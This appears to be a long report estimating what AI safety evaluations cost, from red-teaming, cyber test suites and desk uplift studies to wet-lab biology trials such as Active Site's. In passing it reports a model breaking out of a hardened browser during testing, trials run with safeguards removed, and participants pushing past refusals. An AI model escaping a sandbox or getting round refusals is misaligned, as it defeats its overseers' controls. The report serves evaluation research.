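A firm's price also has to cover work it did before it saw the model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes the company's tests with OpenAI on three sets of cyber tasks. The largest set, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. The flaws are not planted, but someone still has to obtain each product, set it up, choose an objective and check that any claimed success is genuine.

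If that takes a security engineer 20 hours per challenge at $90 an hour, the full set costs about $407,000 in pay. This is close to the $0.4 million METR's post gives for the Virology Capabilities Test. Both sums are several times the estimated fees for the 19 biologists.

When a model finds more flaws, testers have more work to do. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws, which Irregular is reporting to the organisations responsible for the products. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes separate expert-led testing in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. A specialist has to reproduce a flaw like that and establish how serious it is before anyone can report it.

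A firm can spread the cost of a test suite over many models and customers, but perhaps not all of it. CyScenarioBench, another of the sets Irregular used on Astra, tests models on long attacks with many stages. A note on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that each developer's scores on it come from tasks unique to that developer. Separate tasks make it harder for a developer to train its model on questions a competitor will also face, but they presumably cost more to produce.

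Anthropic has also saved money by reusing earlier work. It tested Mythos Preview on two long virology tasks that it had already developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, and didn't change them for this model. For another test, it worked with Dyno Therapeutics, which designs gene therapies with AI and had given the same task to 57 skilled people since 2018. Each was told to spend no more than two or three hours on it. At $150 to $250 an hour, paying 57 such people again would cost $17,100 to $42,750, not including the expense of finding them.

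### An estimate for GPT-5

The next table combines these figures for GPT-5. The low case assumes that OpenAI found its testers without an agency, and the high case assumes that an agency kept a third of what OpenAI paid. Both cases include four outside evaluators (SecureBio, Pattern Labs, METR and Apollo Research), each with three people working full-time for one week in the low case and three weeks in the high case. The team sizes are guesses, and some of these organisations may have covered their own costs.

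| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' fees, 5,000 hours at $70 or $225 | $350,000 | $1,125,000 |
| Agency's share | $0 | $562,500 |
| OpenAI's staff, 1,600 hours at $99 or $250 | $158,400 | $400,000 |
| Outside evaluators' labour, 480 or 1,440 hours at the same staff rates | $47,520 | $360,000 |
| Total | about $556,000 | about $2.4 million |

The total leaves out computing, prizes, legal work, tests by government institutes and the cost of preparing test suites. The high case is unlikely because few of the 400 testers can have been senior biologists, the people a rate of $225 an hour would attract. If OpenAI paid for only 1,760 of the hours, the low total falls to about $329,000.

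Within the table, the hourly rate has the largest effect. Raising it from $70 to $225 adds $775,000 to the fees, and the agency's share rises with them. Of the missing figures, the price firms charge for using their test suites could change the estimate most. Preparing a set the size of FrontierCyber would cost about $102,000 in pay at five hours per challenge, and about $2 million at 100 hours. A developer might pay a small part of that if other customers use the same set, or nearly all of it for tasks that no competitor will see.

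For a small panel like Anthropic's, the number of hours each expert works matters more. Fifteen experts working five hours each would earn $5,250 to $16,900 in total. For two full working weeks each, they would earn $84,000 to $270,000, still less than the estimated $407,000 for preparing the cyber challenges.

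## What does a desk trial of human uplift cost?

A desk trial pays people to work with a model, as a red-teaming campaign does, but it also pays people to work without it and graders to compare the results. Participants need only a computer and a few hours or days, whereas Hong and colleagues' wet-lab trial had 39 four-hour sessions.

OpenAI and RAND published early desk trials in biology in January 2024. Organisers of later trials rarely disclose what they paid, but Zhang and colleagues give hourly rates for their study, a joint project of the data and evaluation company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Their participants earned at most about $44,000 in total. With a rough allowance for staff and grading, the study's estimated cost is between $130,000 and $380,000.

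### Who gets paid at each step

Specialists write the tasks, and their work can cost more than the rest of the trial. The Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million, so a team can save a lot of money by using an existing benchmark. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, report that some of the 16 practitioners they interviewed want organisations to build shared libraries of tasks for this reason. If participants write plans instead of choosing answers, specialists also have to write a marking scheme.

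Recruiting takes staff time before any participants are paid. Novices are easy to find, but staff have to check that they know little about the subject being tested. Participants also need some practice with AI, because people who have never used a chatbot may gain little from one. Researchers can screen for experience or provide training. Paying 100 people $28 each for an hour of training costs $2,800.

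Assigning people at random costs almost nothing, but the design determines how many people the researchers need. If there are many short tasks, everyone can do some with AI and others without it, so the same ten people can serve in both arms. If there is one task that takes two days, each arm needs its own participants, because nobody can do the task afresh a second time.

Supervisors then have to keep the control arm from using AI, which anyone with a phone can reach. The practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and separate schedules for the two arms. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty. An amnesty costs little, but researchers lose data they have already paid for each time a participant confesses.

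The model can change during a trial. One interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and could no longer get the earlier version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to fix the version in advance. For a commercial model, that may take an agreement with the developer.

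The last step is grading, and although participants know whether they have a chatbot, researchers try to keep the graders from knowing. Someone has to remove names and labels from the answers, and graders may still guess from an answer's length or format. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, answers from the AI arm were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

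Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of biology novices. Ten people, most with backgrounds such as film, English or psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program in Python. They did the longer coding tasks, usually one each, and each person worked either with AI or without it throughout. Those working with AI could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

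The coders earned $50 an hour. The "non-coding experts", apparently the paper's term for the ten novices, earned $28. The table multiplies these rates by the maximum time for each of the eight task sets.

| Task set | Maximum hours per attempt | Attempts | Maximum pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | 13 | 15 | $9,750 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 5 | 45 | $11,250 |
| World Class Biology | 6 | 40 | $6,720 |
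| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 | 120 | $5,040 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 | 80 | $3,360 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 | 80 | $3,360 |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 | 56 | $2,352 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 | 18 | $2,016 |
| Total | | 454 | $43,848 |

The attempts include both arms. The four coding tasks had 15 participants each, which makes 60 attempts. That is plausible for 47 people if a few did more than one task. All 454 attempts would take at most 1,236 hours. Participants could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check, and if they used half the time on average, their total pay was about $22,000. It may have been lower still, because the acknowledgements mention "engineering volunteers", so some participants may have been unpaid.

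Most participants in the written tasks were in-person staff, so recruiting and supervising them probably cost little. A team without such staff would pay more for both.

#### What the money bought

Access to AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), while accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, and experts who had only the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also scored higher than the experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3% to 31.0%), but lower on the molecular biology questions (25.3% to 32.5%).

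Long-Form Virology, the task that cost the most per participant, showed no gain from AI. Each participant could earn $650 for up to 13 hours' work. The AI arm scored 53.4% and the control arm 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect AI didn't help because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed AI to find it. They had also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions. Trying the task on two people first would have cost $1,300 in pay and might have revealed the missing section, though probably not the effect of providing the paper.

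#### Grading and staff

Most of the answers were multiple-choice, so a program can mark them. If specialists spent two hours marking each of the 15 virology designs and half an hour on each of the 40 World Class Biology answers, they would need 50 hours. That would cost $3,500 to $11,250 at the hourly rates of $70 and $225 used above for red-teamers.

The expert comparison adds to this cost unless the team reused answers collected when the benchmarks were built. Getting one expert answer to each of the 140 questions in the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests takes 35 to 70 hours, at 15 to 30 minutes per question, and costs $2,450 to $15,750.

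Staff probably cost much more than either. At $99 an hour, the estimate used earlier for a specialist at OpenAI, a month of one person's work costs $17,160, so three months of one researcher's time would cost more than all the participants together. The paper has 19 authors. If they spent a combined six months on it, their time cost about $103,000, and if each spent one month, about $326,000.

Adding participants' pay and grading gives a total of about $128,000 in the low case and $381,000 in the high case. Neither total includes computing, the expert comparison or writing the eight task sets, which the team took from existing benchmarks. A team that first had to commission a test like the Virology Capabilities Test would spend more than twice the high total.

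### Developers' own trials

Developers' trials have fewer participants, but their work is harder to grade. In trials around the release of its Claude 4 models in 2025, Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

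Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's trials as tests of novices, and note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Ten novices working two eight-hour days at $28 an hour would earn $4,480. If two experts each spent three hours grading each novice's plan at $225 an hour, grading would cost $13,500, about three times as much. Although the outlay on participants was very small, the results of Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

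In April 2026, Anthropic recruited biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or defence for its trials of Claude Mythos Preview. They had to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure in one trial and a detailed plan for a catastrophic scenario in another. The table shows the cost of both trials and of an earlier round of the protocol trial, assuming every participant used the full 16 hours allowed.

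| Trial | Participants | Hours | Pay at $70 an hour | Pay at $225 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol, Claude Opus 4.5 and its control arm | 21 | 336 | $23,520 | $75,600 |
| Protocol, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and a control arm | 28 | 448 | $31,360 | $100,800 |
| Scenario, Mythos Preview | 10 | 160 | $11,200 | $36,000 |

Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point rubric with 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have regarded an average below 1.8 as notable. It reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the control arm, which had only six people.

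The group using Opus 4.5 recorded 5.6 failures, doing better than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. Both groups had ten people, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Either the extra day or chance could explain the better result, so such comparisons are fragile. Paying for more participants would reduce the effect of chance, and keeping conditions the same across groups would cost almost nothing.

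The scenario trial saved money by omitting a control arm. Several outside experts judged how much the model had helped and whether each plan would work, and Anthropic compared the results with those for earlier models. The graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. If three graders spent three hours on each of the ten plans, their pay would be $6,300 to $20,250, more than half of what the participants earned.

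Anthropic went further in this direction in June with an exercise on plant disease using Claude Mythos 5. Teams of two worked with the model for two days, and expert graders estimated that the results would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Each team's 32 hours cost $2,240 to $7,200. Paying people to do the 40 to 95 days of work without AI would cost $22,400 to $53,200 per team, even at $70 an hour. Asking graders for an estimate is far cheaper, but the estimate is their opinion of how long the work would have taken rather than a timed result.

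### Cybersecurity

Much of the work in cybersecurity trials can be marked automatically, since a participant either gets into the target system or doesn't. The expense is in building the targets instead. Meta's 2024 trial didn't pay its 62 participants, who were volunteers, but the largest recent trial was much bigger.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical skills, attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. About half of them had AI and the rest did not. If each had a single eight-hour session, they worked 1,256 hours. Paying them would cost about $35,000 at the $28 an hour paid to Scale AI's novices, or $113,000 at $90 an hour,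 the most Mercor offered software engineers for safety work. Two full-time staff over the five months would add about $172,000.

AI raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. The estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so Aguirre and colleagues learned little about differences in completion from the hours spent on them. They did get some information from partial progress. Novices with AI gained most on the opening questions of each attack, which suggests that the models helped people get started and keep going.

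Refusals also used up paid time. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. To measure the most a model could contribute, a developer can remove the safeguards, as Anthropic did, but the trial then no longer measures what the public could do with the product.

In June, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they had given the same challenges to newer models working as agents. The agents solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, and the whole set cost less than $20 in computing. They argue that future tests need defenders who detect and counter the attack. Such tests are much more expensive to build, and the results depend on how good the defenders are.

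*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a smaller trial focused on defence, which tests whether AI helps people fix security flaws. The design recruits freelance developers through the hiring platform Upwork and sets a target of 60 valid participants, each working both with and without AI for a fixed fee. The analysis excludes anyone who fails both training exercises. If a quarter of recruits did so, the trial would need to recruit 80 people. At an assumed three hours each and $60 to $90 an hour, their pay would total $14,400 to $21,600.

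#### Timing people without AI

Some researchers only need to know how long a task takes a skilled person, so they can compare a model's performance with that time. METR timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing a task and for being faster than others.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses 286 of these times, from about 460 attempts. The rest include failures, attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools, and attempts at tasks outside the set under study. A budget based only on successful attempts would cover about 62% of the cost if every discarded attempt had taken as long as a successful one.

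### When people don't want to work without AI

METR's trials with software developers show that a control arm can become harder to fill as AI improves. Experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their normal work, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for each task.

In the original trial, which ran from February to June 2025, METR paid developers $150 an hour and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. For a new trial that began in August, it cut the rate to $50. In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that the new data were unreliable. More developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

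The second trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and over 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones an estimated 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit were missing from the trial.

Assuming a task took two hours on average, 800 tasks cost about $80,000 at $50 an hour and would have cost $240,000 at the old rate of $150. METR thinks the lower pay probably contributed to the problem, but that the main cause was developers' higher expectations of AI. Paying the extra $160,000 might therefore have only partly solved the problem.

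A simple calculation shows why pay matters more as models improve. Suppose a developer has two similar tasks, and may use AI on only one. With AI a task takes *t* hours, and without it *k* times as long. The developer earns *p* dollars an hour for all the time spent, which is *p*(1 + *k*)*t* altogether, but loses (*k* − 1)*t* hours compared with using AI for both. Taking part is worthwhile only if the developer values an hour at less than

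*p*(*k* + 1)/(*k* − 1).

When AI halves the time, *k* is 2, and pay of $50 an hour is enough for anyone who values an hour at less than $150. One of METR's developers described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. At that ratio, $50 an hour is enough only for people who value an hour at less than about $61, and $150 an hour is enough for those who value it at less than about $183. The calculation does not include boredom, which the developers' comments suggest is also a deterrent.

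METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay rates. It may also give developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from withholding tasks they dislike. Someone would then have to write those tasks, whereas the original design got tasks free from the developers' own projects.

### Can a trial cost $10,000 per model?

One informal estimate puts the cost of measuring uplift in software engineering at about $10,000 for each new model. It assumes 50 tasks that take an hour on average with AI, with two or three engineers on each. With three engineers, the work takes 150 hours, so the estimate implies a rate of about $67 an hour. That is realistic, since it falls within the range Mercor offered software engineers.

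The same estimate allows perhaps ten times as much for experts in fields such as cybersecurity or AI research. Spread over 150 hours, $100,000 is $667 an hour, about three times the highest rate in Mercor's listings for biologists, $225 an hour. At that rate, the 150 hours would cost $33,750. The higher figure makes sense if the experts' tasks take several hours each, but it is too high for the same 50 one-hour tasks.

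The $10,000 is mostly pay for people working with AI. It leaves out the control arm, on the assumption that researchers already know or can estimate how long the tasks take unaided. It also leaves out writing the tasks, marking anything a program can't check, and the staff who run the trial. The next table adds these at $70 an hour, except staff, who cost $17,160 a month as before. It assumes each task takes three hours to do without AI and ten hours to write and check, and marking takes half an hour per attempt.

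| Item | First model | Next model, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers with AI, 150 hours | $10,500 | $10,500 |
| Engineers without AI, 450 hours | $31,500 | $0 |
| Writing and checking 50 tasks | $35,000 | $0 |
| Marking | $10,500 | $5,250 |
| One month of staff time | $17,160 | $17,160 |
| Total | $104,660 | $32,910 |

The second column is the fairer one to compare with a per-model estimate, and it is still three times as high. It also depends on reusing the old control times, which become less useful as engineers' skills and everyday tools change. Collecting new ones would add at least $31,500, or $67,500 if engineers demanded the $150 an hour that METR first paid. The engineers also have to be new, because someone who has already solved a task will be faster the next time.

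The $10,000 figure is reasonable for a quick check on whether a new model speeds up ordinary programming, if the tasks already exist and a program can mark them. For a trial about biological weapons, the organisers have to write the tasks and vet everyone who sees them or the answers. The participants write long plans that only specialists can judge.

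## What does a wet-lab trial cost?

Active Site's wet-lab trial in the summer of 2025 cost $1.9 million, according to the METR post by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants. They attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, so the trial cost about $84 per participant-hour in the laboratory ($1.9 million ÷ 22,644 hours).

The wet-lab trial was cheaper per participant-hour than the Scale AI and SecureBio desk study, which cost $207 to $308 an hour for each participant by the estimates above. It cost more in total because it had more participants and each spent much longer on it, an average of 148 hours against at most 22 in the desk study. The pace depends largely on biology, since cells take days to grow however many people take part.

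### Eight weeks with 153 novices

The sessions ran five days a week from 26 June to 22 August. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. After a four-hour introduction to using AI, 77 joined the AI arm and 76 the internet-only arm.

Hong and colleagues set participants five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a low-risk virus that cannot reproduce by itself, and measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received no laboratory training. They had to find a method and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

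The main outcome was success in all three middle tasks, which the researchers call the core sequence. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the internet-only arm (6.6%) completed it. The trial therefore cost about $211,000 per person who completed the sequence. With so few successes, it could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

AI looked more useful in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded against 55.3% of the other arm, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% to 62.5%) and significant. The AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner. In DNA assembly, 16% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 18% of the other arm.

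Hong and colleagues got more evidence from the same spending by recording partial progress. They tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and 21 of those steps were reached by a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowers the success rate, to 2.62. These analyses cost little once participants have done the work, but they are weaker evidence than the main outcome. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished, and someone who gets further through a procedure may still fail at the end.

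### Where the $1.9 million went

Righetti gives only the total, but a recruitment advertisement allows a rough breakdown. Mercor's *Chemistry Specialist*, a reposted listing whose title has little to do with the job, sought beginners for a study by Active Site, then called Panoplia Labs. It offered $333.33 for 20 hours a week, plus $1,000 for completing the study. Over the advertised 12 weeks, the pay comes to $5,000, or about $21 an hour. Mercor's *Physics Specialist*, which may be for the same trial, offered up to $21 an hour.

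The trial lasted eight weeks instead of 12, so the final pay terms may have differed from those advertised. At the advertised weekly rate, pay for 22,644 hours was about $377,000. If the 128 people with good attendance all received the bonus, total pay was about $505,000, or 27% of the budget and $22 of the $84 an hour. If Active Site paid everyone the full $5,000 anyway, the total was $765,000, or 40% of the budget.

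The next table divides the rest among the other items, on the assumption that the $1.9 million includes the salaries of the four people who worked on the trial for over a year. It counts one year for each. The low figure per person is an assumed $100,000 a year with benefits, and the high figure is the $206,000 estimated earlier for OpenAI's biosafety specialist.

| Item | Calculation | Estimated cost |
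|---|---|---|
| Participants' pay | 22,644 hours at $16.67, plus 128 bonuses of $1,000 | $505,000 |
| Core team | 4 people for a year at $100,000 or $206,000 | $400,000–824,000 |
| Safety officers | 624 hours at an assumed $40 | $25,000 |
| Laptops and phones | 153 sets at an assumed $400 | $61,000 |
| DNA sequencing | 20 samples per participant at an assumed $15 | $46,000 |
| Everything else | remainder | $439,000–863,000 |

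The last line has to cover premises, instruments, materials, assessors, pilots, recruitment, insurance and administration. That comes to $2,900 to $5,600 per participant, which is plausible for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The AI arm's computing cost is too small to list separately, since the heaviest user used about 1.4 million tokens.

Another team might have to pay more than $1.9 million for the same trial. Hong and colleagues thank several companies, including a laboratory landlord, a sequencing firm and a maker of cell counters, for contributions to the study's operations. Those contributions may have included discounts or free services.

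The completion bonus was probably worth paying. When a participant leaves in the last week, the study loses most of the value of the several thousand dollars it has spent on their supervision, materials and space. A $1,000 bonus is 8% of the average cost per participant. Even with the bonus, 25 people dropped out or missed too many sessions, which raises the cost per person with good attendance to about $14,800.

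### Why a laboratory is expensive

#### Preparation and pilots

Someone has to run every task before novices attempt it. Active Site advertised for a research associate to run pilot experiments that estimate how much time and material a task needs, prepare biological materials for the uplift studies, and test the samples that participants hand in.

Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to predict that 18.8% of the internet-only arm in the 2025 trial would complete the core sequence, nearly three times the share that did. The first surprise was pipetting, which everyone had to pass before starting anything else. So few passed that the team added an easier standard on the second day and decided that anyone still stuck on day 10 could move on.

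A day when nobody makes progress costs $10,200 in participants' pay alone. Putting 12 more people through a full eight-week pilot would probably have exposed these problems. It would have cost about $43,000 in pay, or 2% of the budget, but also taken two months of laboratory and staff time and delayed the trial.

#### Approval and safety

The ethics board and a biosafety committee both reviewed the protocol, and the team had to submit each amendment for approval. Trained safety officers watched the participants throughout. Two rooms were open for eight hours on each of 39 days, so one officer per room comes to the 624 hours in the table.

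Active Site limited this cost by choosing low-risk materials and keeping the tasks separate, so that their products would not combine into something hazardous. This let beginners work in biosafety level 1 and 2 laboratories without close instruction. Anything more dangerous would have required a higher-security laboratory, which is more expensive to run and unsuitable for 153 beginners learning by trial and error.

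#### Rooms and shifts

Giving each arm its own space adds rent and duplicates some instruments. Active Site offset part of this cost by running morning and afternoon shifts. If the shifts were equal in size, each arm needed about 38 workstations instead of 77.

Participants first chose a shift, and a statistician then randomised them within each shift so that neither room would be too full. But running shifts means supervisors have to be there all day.

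#### Keeping AI out

Active Site blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search results. It also blocked email and messaging, because help from a friend with a biology degree could also spoil the comparison. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them.

In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet-only arm admitted occasionally using AI. Excluding them did not change any conclusion. The equipment costs little compared with the $1.9 million that could be wasted if people in the control arm secretly used AI.

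#### Materials and tests

Material costs are hard to predict when participants can repeat a task without limit, because those who struggle use the most materials. The trial capped sequencing, which checks whether a participant has assembled the right DNA, at eight samples per person per day. At $15 a sample, sequencing for someone who used the full allowance for 20 sessions would cost $2,400, about a fifth of the average spending per participant.

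The models' bad advice probably added to the cost of the DNA task. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no better at requesting the right ones. Each wrong request takes up staff time and may waste stock.

Supplies also affected the results. The team could provide only a small amount of one ingredient for the virus task, and later lowered the pass mark to what its own staff achieved. The team did this before learning which samples came from which arm, so the change could not have favoured either one.

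Staff mixed the two arms' samples and tested them in batches so that assessors couldn't guess which arm a sample came from. Instruments produced most of the measurements, so a laboratory sample is less open to dispute than a written plan. But someone has to run the instruments every day for as long as participants keep submitting samples.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Researchers can still answer practical questions with a much smaller study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a United States government research centre. The researchers recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab and gave five of them access to OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. The task, which took about three days, was to get harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein,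 and everyone could try twice.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. Chemical analysis found the protein in three samples from the AI group and two from the other group. With only five people in each group, each person accounts for 20 percentage points, so these results are compatible with either a large benefit from AI or none.

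The staff also helped anyone who was stuck, so that every participant got as far as possible. This produced more observations from a small group but weakened the comparison, because the people without AI got some of the help that the study was trying to measure. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that their task was too easy to separate the two groups well, and that finding a better one could take an immense investment in testing candidate tasks.

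The pilot was more informative about how people use AI at a laboratory bench. In early tests with a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech, volunteers found these features distracting and relied on the text instead. Its instructions also included pressing red buttons on equipment that had none. The team switched to o1 and text for the final version. If the team had discovered these problems in the first week of a large trial, it would already have hired the participants.

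Romero-Severson and colleagues report that the laboratory's internal research fund paid for their study and that OpenAI provided access to the models. They don't say how much the fund paid. The ten participants spent 36 person-days on the task, according to the daily results. At eight hours a day and an assumed $100 an hour for an employee's time, that is $28,800, and one observer for each participant doubles it to $57,600. Two staff for three months, at the $17,160 a month each used earlier, would add about $103,000. A pilot like this might cost about $161,000 before materials and laboratory space, or about a twelfth as much as Active Site's trial.

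Direct observation becomes expensive in a larger study. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that staff watch participants at all times, ideally with several observers taking notes independently. One observer per participant in Active Site's trial would have added 22,644 hours of work, or about $906,000 at $40 an hour. Active Site instead used software to record participants' searches, conversations with AI and time on each website, and had participants keep laboratory notebooks. These records are much cheaper, but they don't show what people do with their hands, which matters in a trial of practical skill.

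Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also published results from hands-on laboratory studies. Hong and colleagues describe these studies, along with the Los Alamos work, as rare and either very small (ten or fewer people) or short. Studies on that scale can show whether a task is safe and roughly how long it takes. However, they can detect only very large effects, and short ones cannot include weeks of growing and checking cells.

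### New rounds in 2026

Active Site has said it intends to repeat its trial, and it advertised two more rounds for beginners in 2026. The round in its *Summer Humanities Fellow* listing was scheduled for 26 June to 21 August, and the one in its *Research Protocol Technician* listing for 24 September to 20 November. In both, participants work either with or without AI for the full eight weeks. MATS's *Active Site*, a page for applicants to a research mentoring programme, mentions a new novice uplift study in 2026 that is expected to produce data including chat logs, notebooks and surveys.

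Pay has gone up since 2025. Both listings offered $26.25 an hour and a bonus of $230 to $2,400. Excluding public holidays, each round has 40 four-hour days, so a participant with full attendance earns $4,200 in wages, or $4,430 to $6,600 including the bonus. On the terms advertised in 2025, someone who attended all 39 sessions would have earned about $3,600.

Several changes could explain the increase. The 2025 advertisement was for students with high grades, while the new ones are also open to graduates and, in most subjects outside biology, doctoral students, who can usually earn more elsewhere. The autumn round also clashes with university teaching. The bonus has a wide range, which suggests that Active Site now rewards results as well as attendance, although it doesn't explain in the listings how it sets the amount.

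Each new round may be smaller than the 2025 trial. The listings say participants will work alongside about 40 others, which may be everyone in the round or just one shift. Pay for 41 people would total $182,000 to $271,000.

Active Site has also hired people for longer projects:

- Panoplia Laboratories' *Molecular Biology Technician*, apparently from early 2026, offered $30 an hour for six weeks of making genes and a $1,000 bonus for success, or $5,500 in total.
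- Active Site's *Synthetic Biology Associate* was for 16 weeks from 30 March, at 25 hours a week. Associates would assemble genes with the help of AI and manage their own research budgets.
- Active Site's *Molecular Biology Associate*, for the autumn, offered $30 an hour and a $2,000 performance bonus for 12 or 16 weeks of DNA assembly. That is about $9,200 or $11,600 per person.

These listings don't mention a comparison group, so the projects may be pilots or simple measurements of what people can do. They do indicate what it costs to give participants more time. At the highest rate, paying one person for 16 weeks costs nearly as much as the 2025 trial's total cost per participant. Giving participants a research budget is a sensible way to limit spending on materials, and is more realistic than giving them free supplies.

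MATS also lists a possible project that would use the records of real participants to build a computer simulation of a wet-lab study, which new models could then attempt quickly. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend something similar, with one or a few large trials as the basis for cheaper tests. Both plans require funding for enough laboratory work to check that the simulation is accurate.

### Trials that would cost more

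Active Site's trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine their separate tasks into one continuous piece of work. Including these would make the trial longer, and each extra week would cost about $51,000 in participants' pay at the 2025 rate, plus rent and supervision.

Testing trained biologists would cost much more. If Active Site had paid $70 an hour for all 22,644 hours, the total would have risen from $1.9 million to about $3 million. At $225 an hour, it would have reached $6.5 million. Biologists would finish these tasks sooner, though, so a trial would need harder ones. Righetti adds in the METR post that expert teams are hard to recruit and that success is hard to define when the work is new. Whether a novice has grown the cells is a yes-or-no question, but a novel design may need a panel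 of other experts to judge it.

A chemistry trial would have different expenses. Active Site says researchers could extend its method to other practical skills, including chemical synthesis. Participants might need less time, because many reactions take hours, while growing cells takes days or weeks. But a chemistry laboratory needs strong ventilation and solvent disposal, and beginners working with flammable or toxic substances would probably need closer supervision than those in Active Site's trial.

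*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the recent biology trials, proposes a test in which novices design experiments with AI, and trained staff or an automated laboratory carry them out. The novices could work at a desk for a few days, which would reduce the total spent on their pay and remove the need to train and supervise them at the bench, but the organisers would have to pay for laboratory runs. At an assumed $1,000 a run, three runs for each of 153 people would cost $459,000, close to the estimated $505,000 that Active Site spent on participants' pay.

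## How many participants are needed, and what does a clearer answer cost?

Active Site's $1.9 million trial could not show whether AI made novices somewhat more or somewhat less likely to complete the core sequence. Detecting a doubling of the success rate would have required about 640 participants instead of 153 and cost roughly $4 million to $8 million. The number of participants needed depends on how often people succeed without AI, how large an effect has to be to matter, and how much risk of a wrong answer the researchers accept.

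### The formula

For a trial that compares success rates in two arms of equal size, a standard approximation is

*n* = (*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

- *n* is the number of people in each arm.
- *p*₁ is the success rate researchers expect without AI, and *p*₂ the rate with it.
- *z*<sub>α</sub> reflects the risk of a false alarm. At a 5% risk it is 1.96 for a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, and 1.645 for a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement.
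- *z*<sub>β</sub> reflects statistical power. It is 0.84 for 80% power, 1.28 for 90% and 1.645 for 95%.

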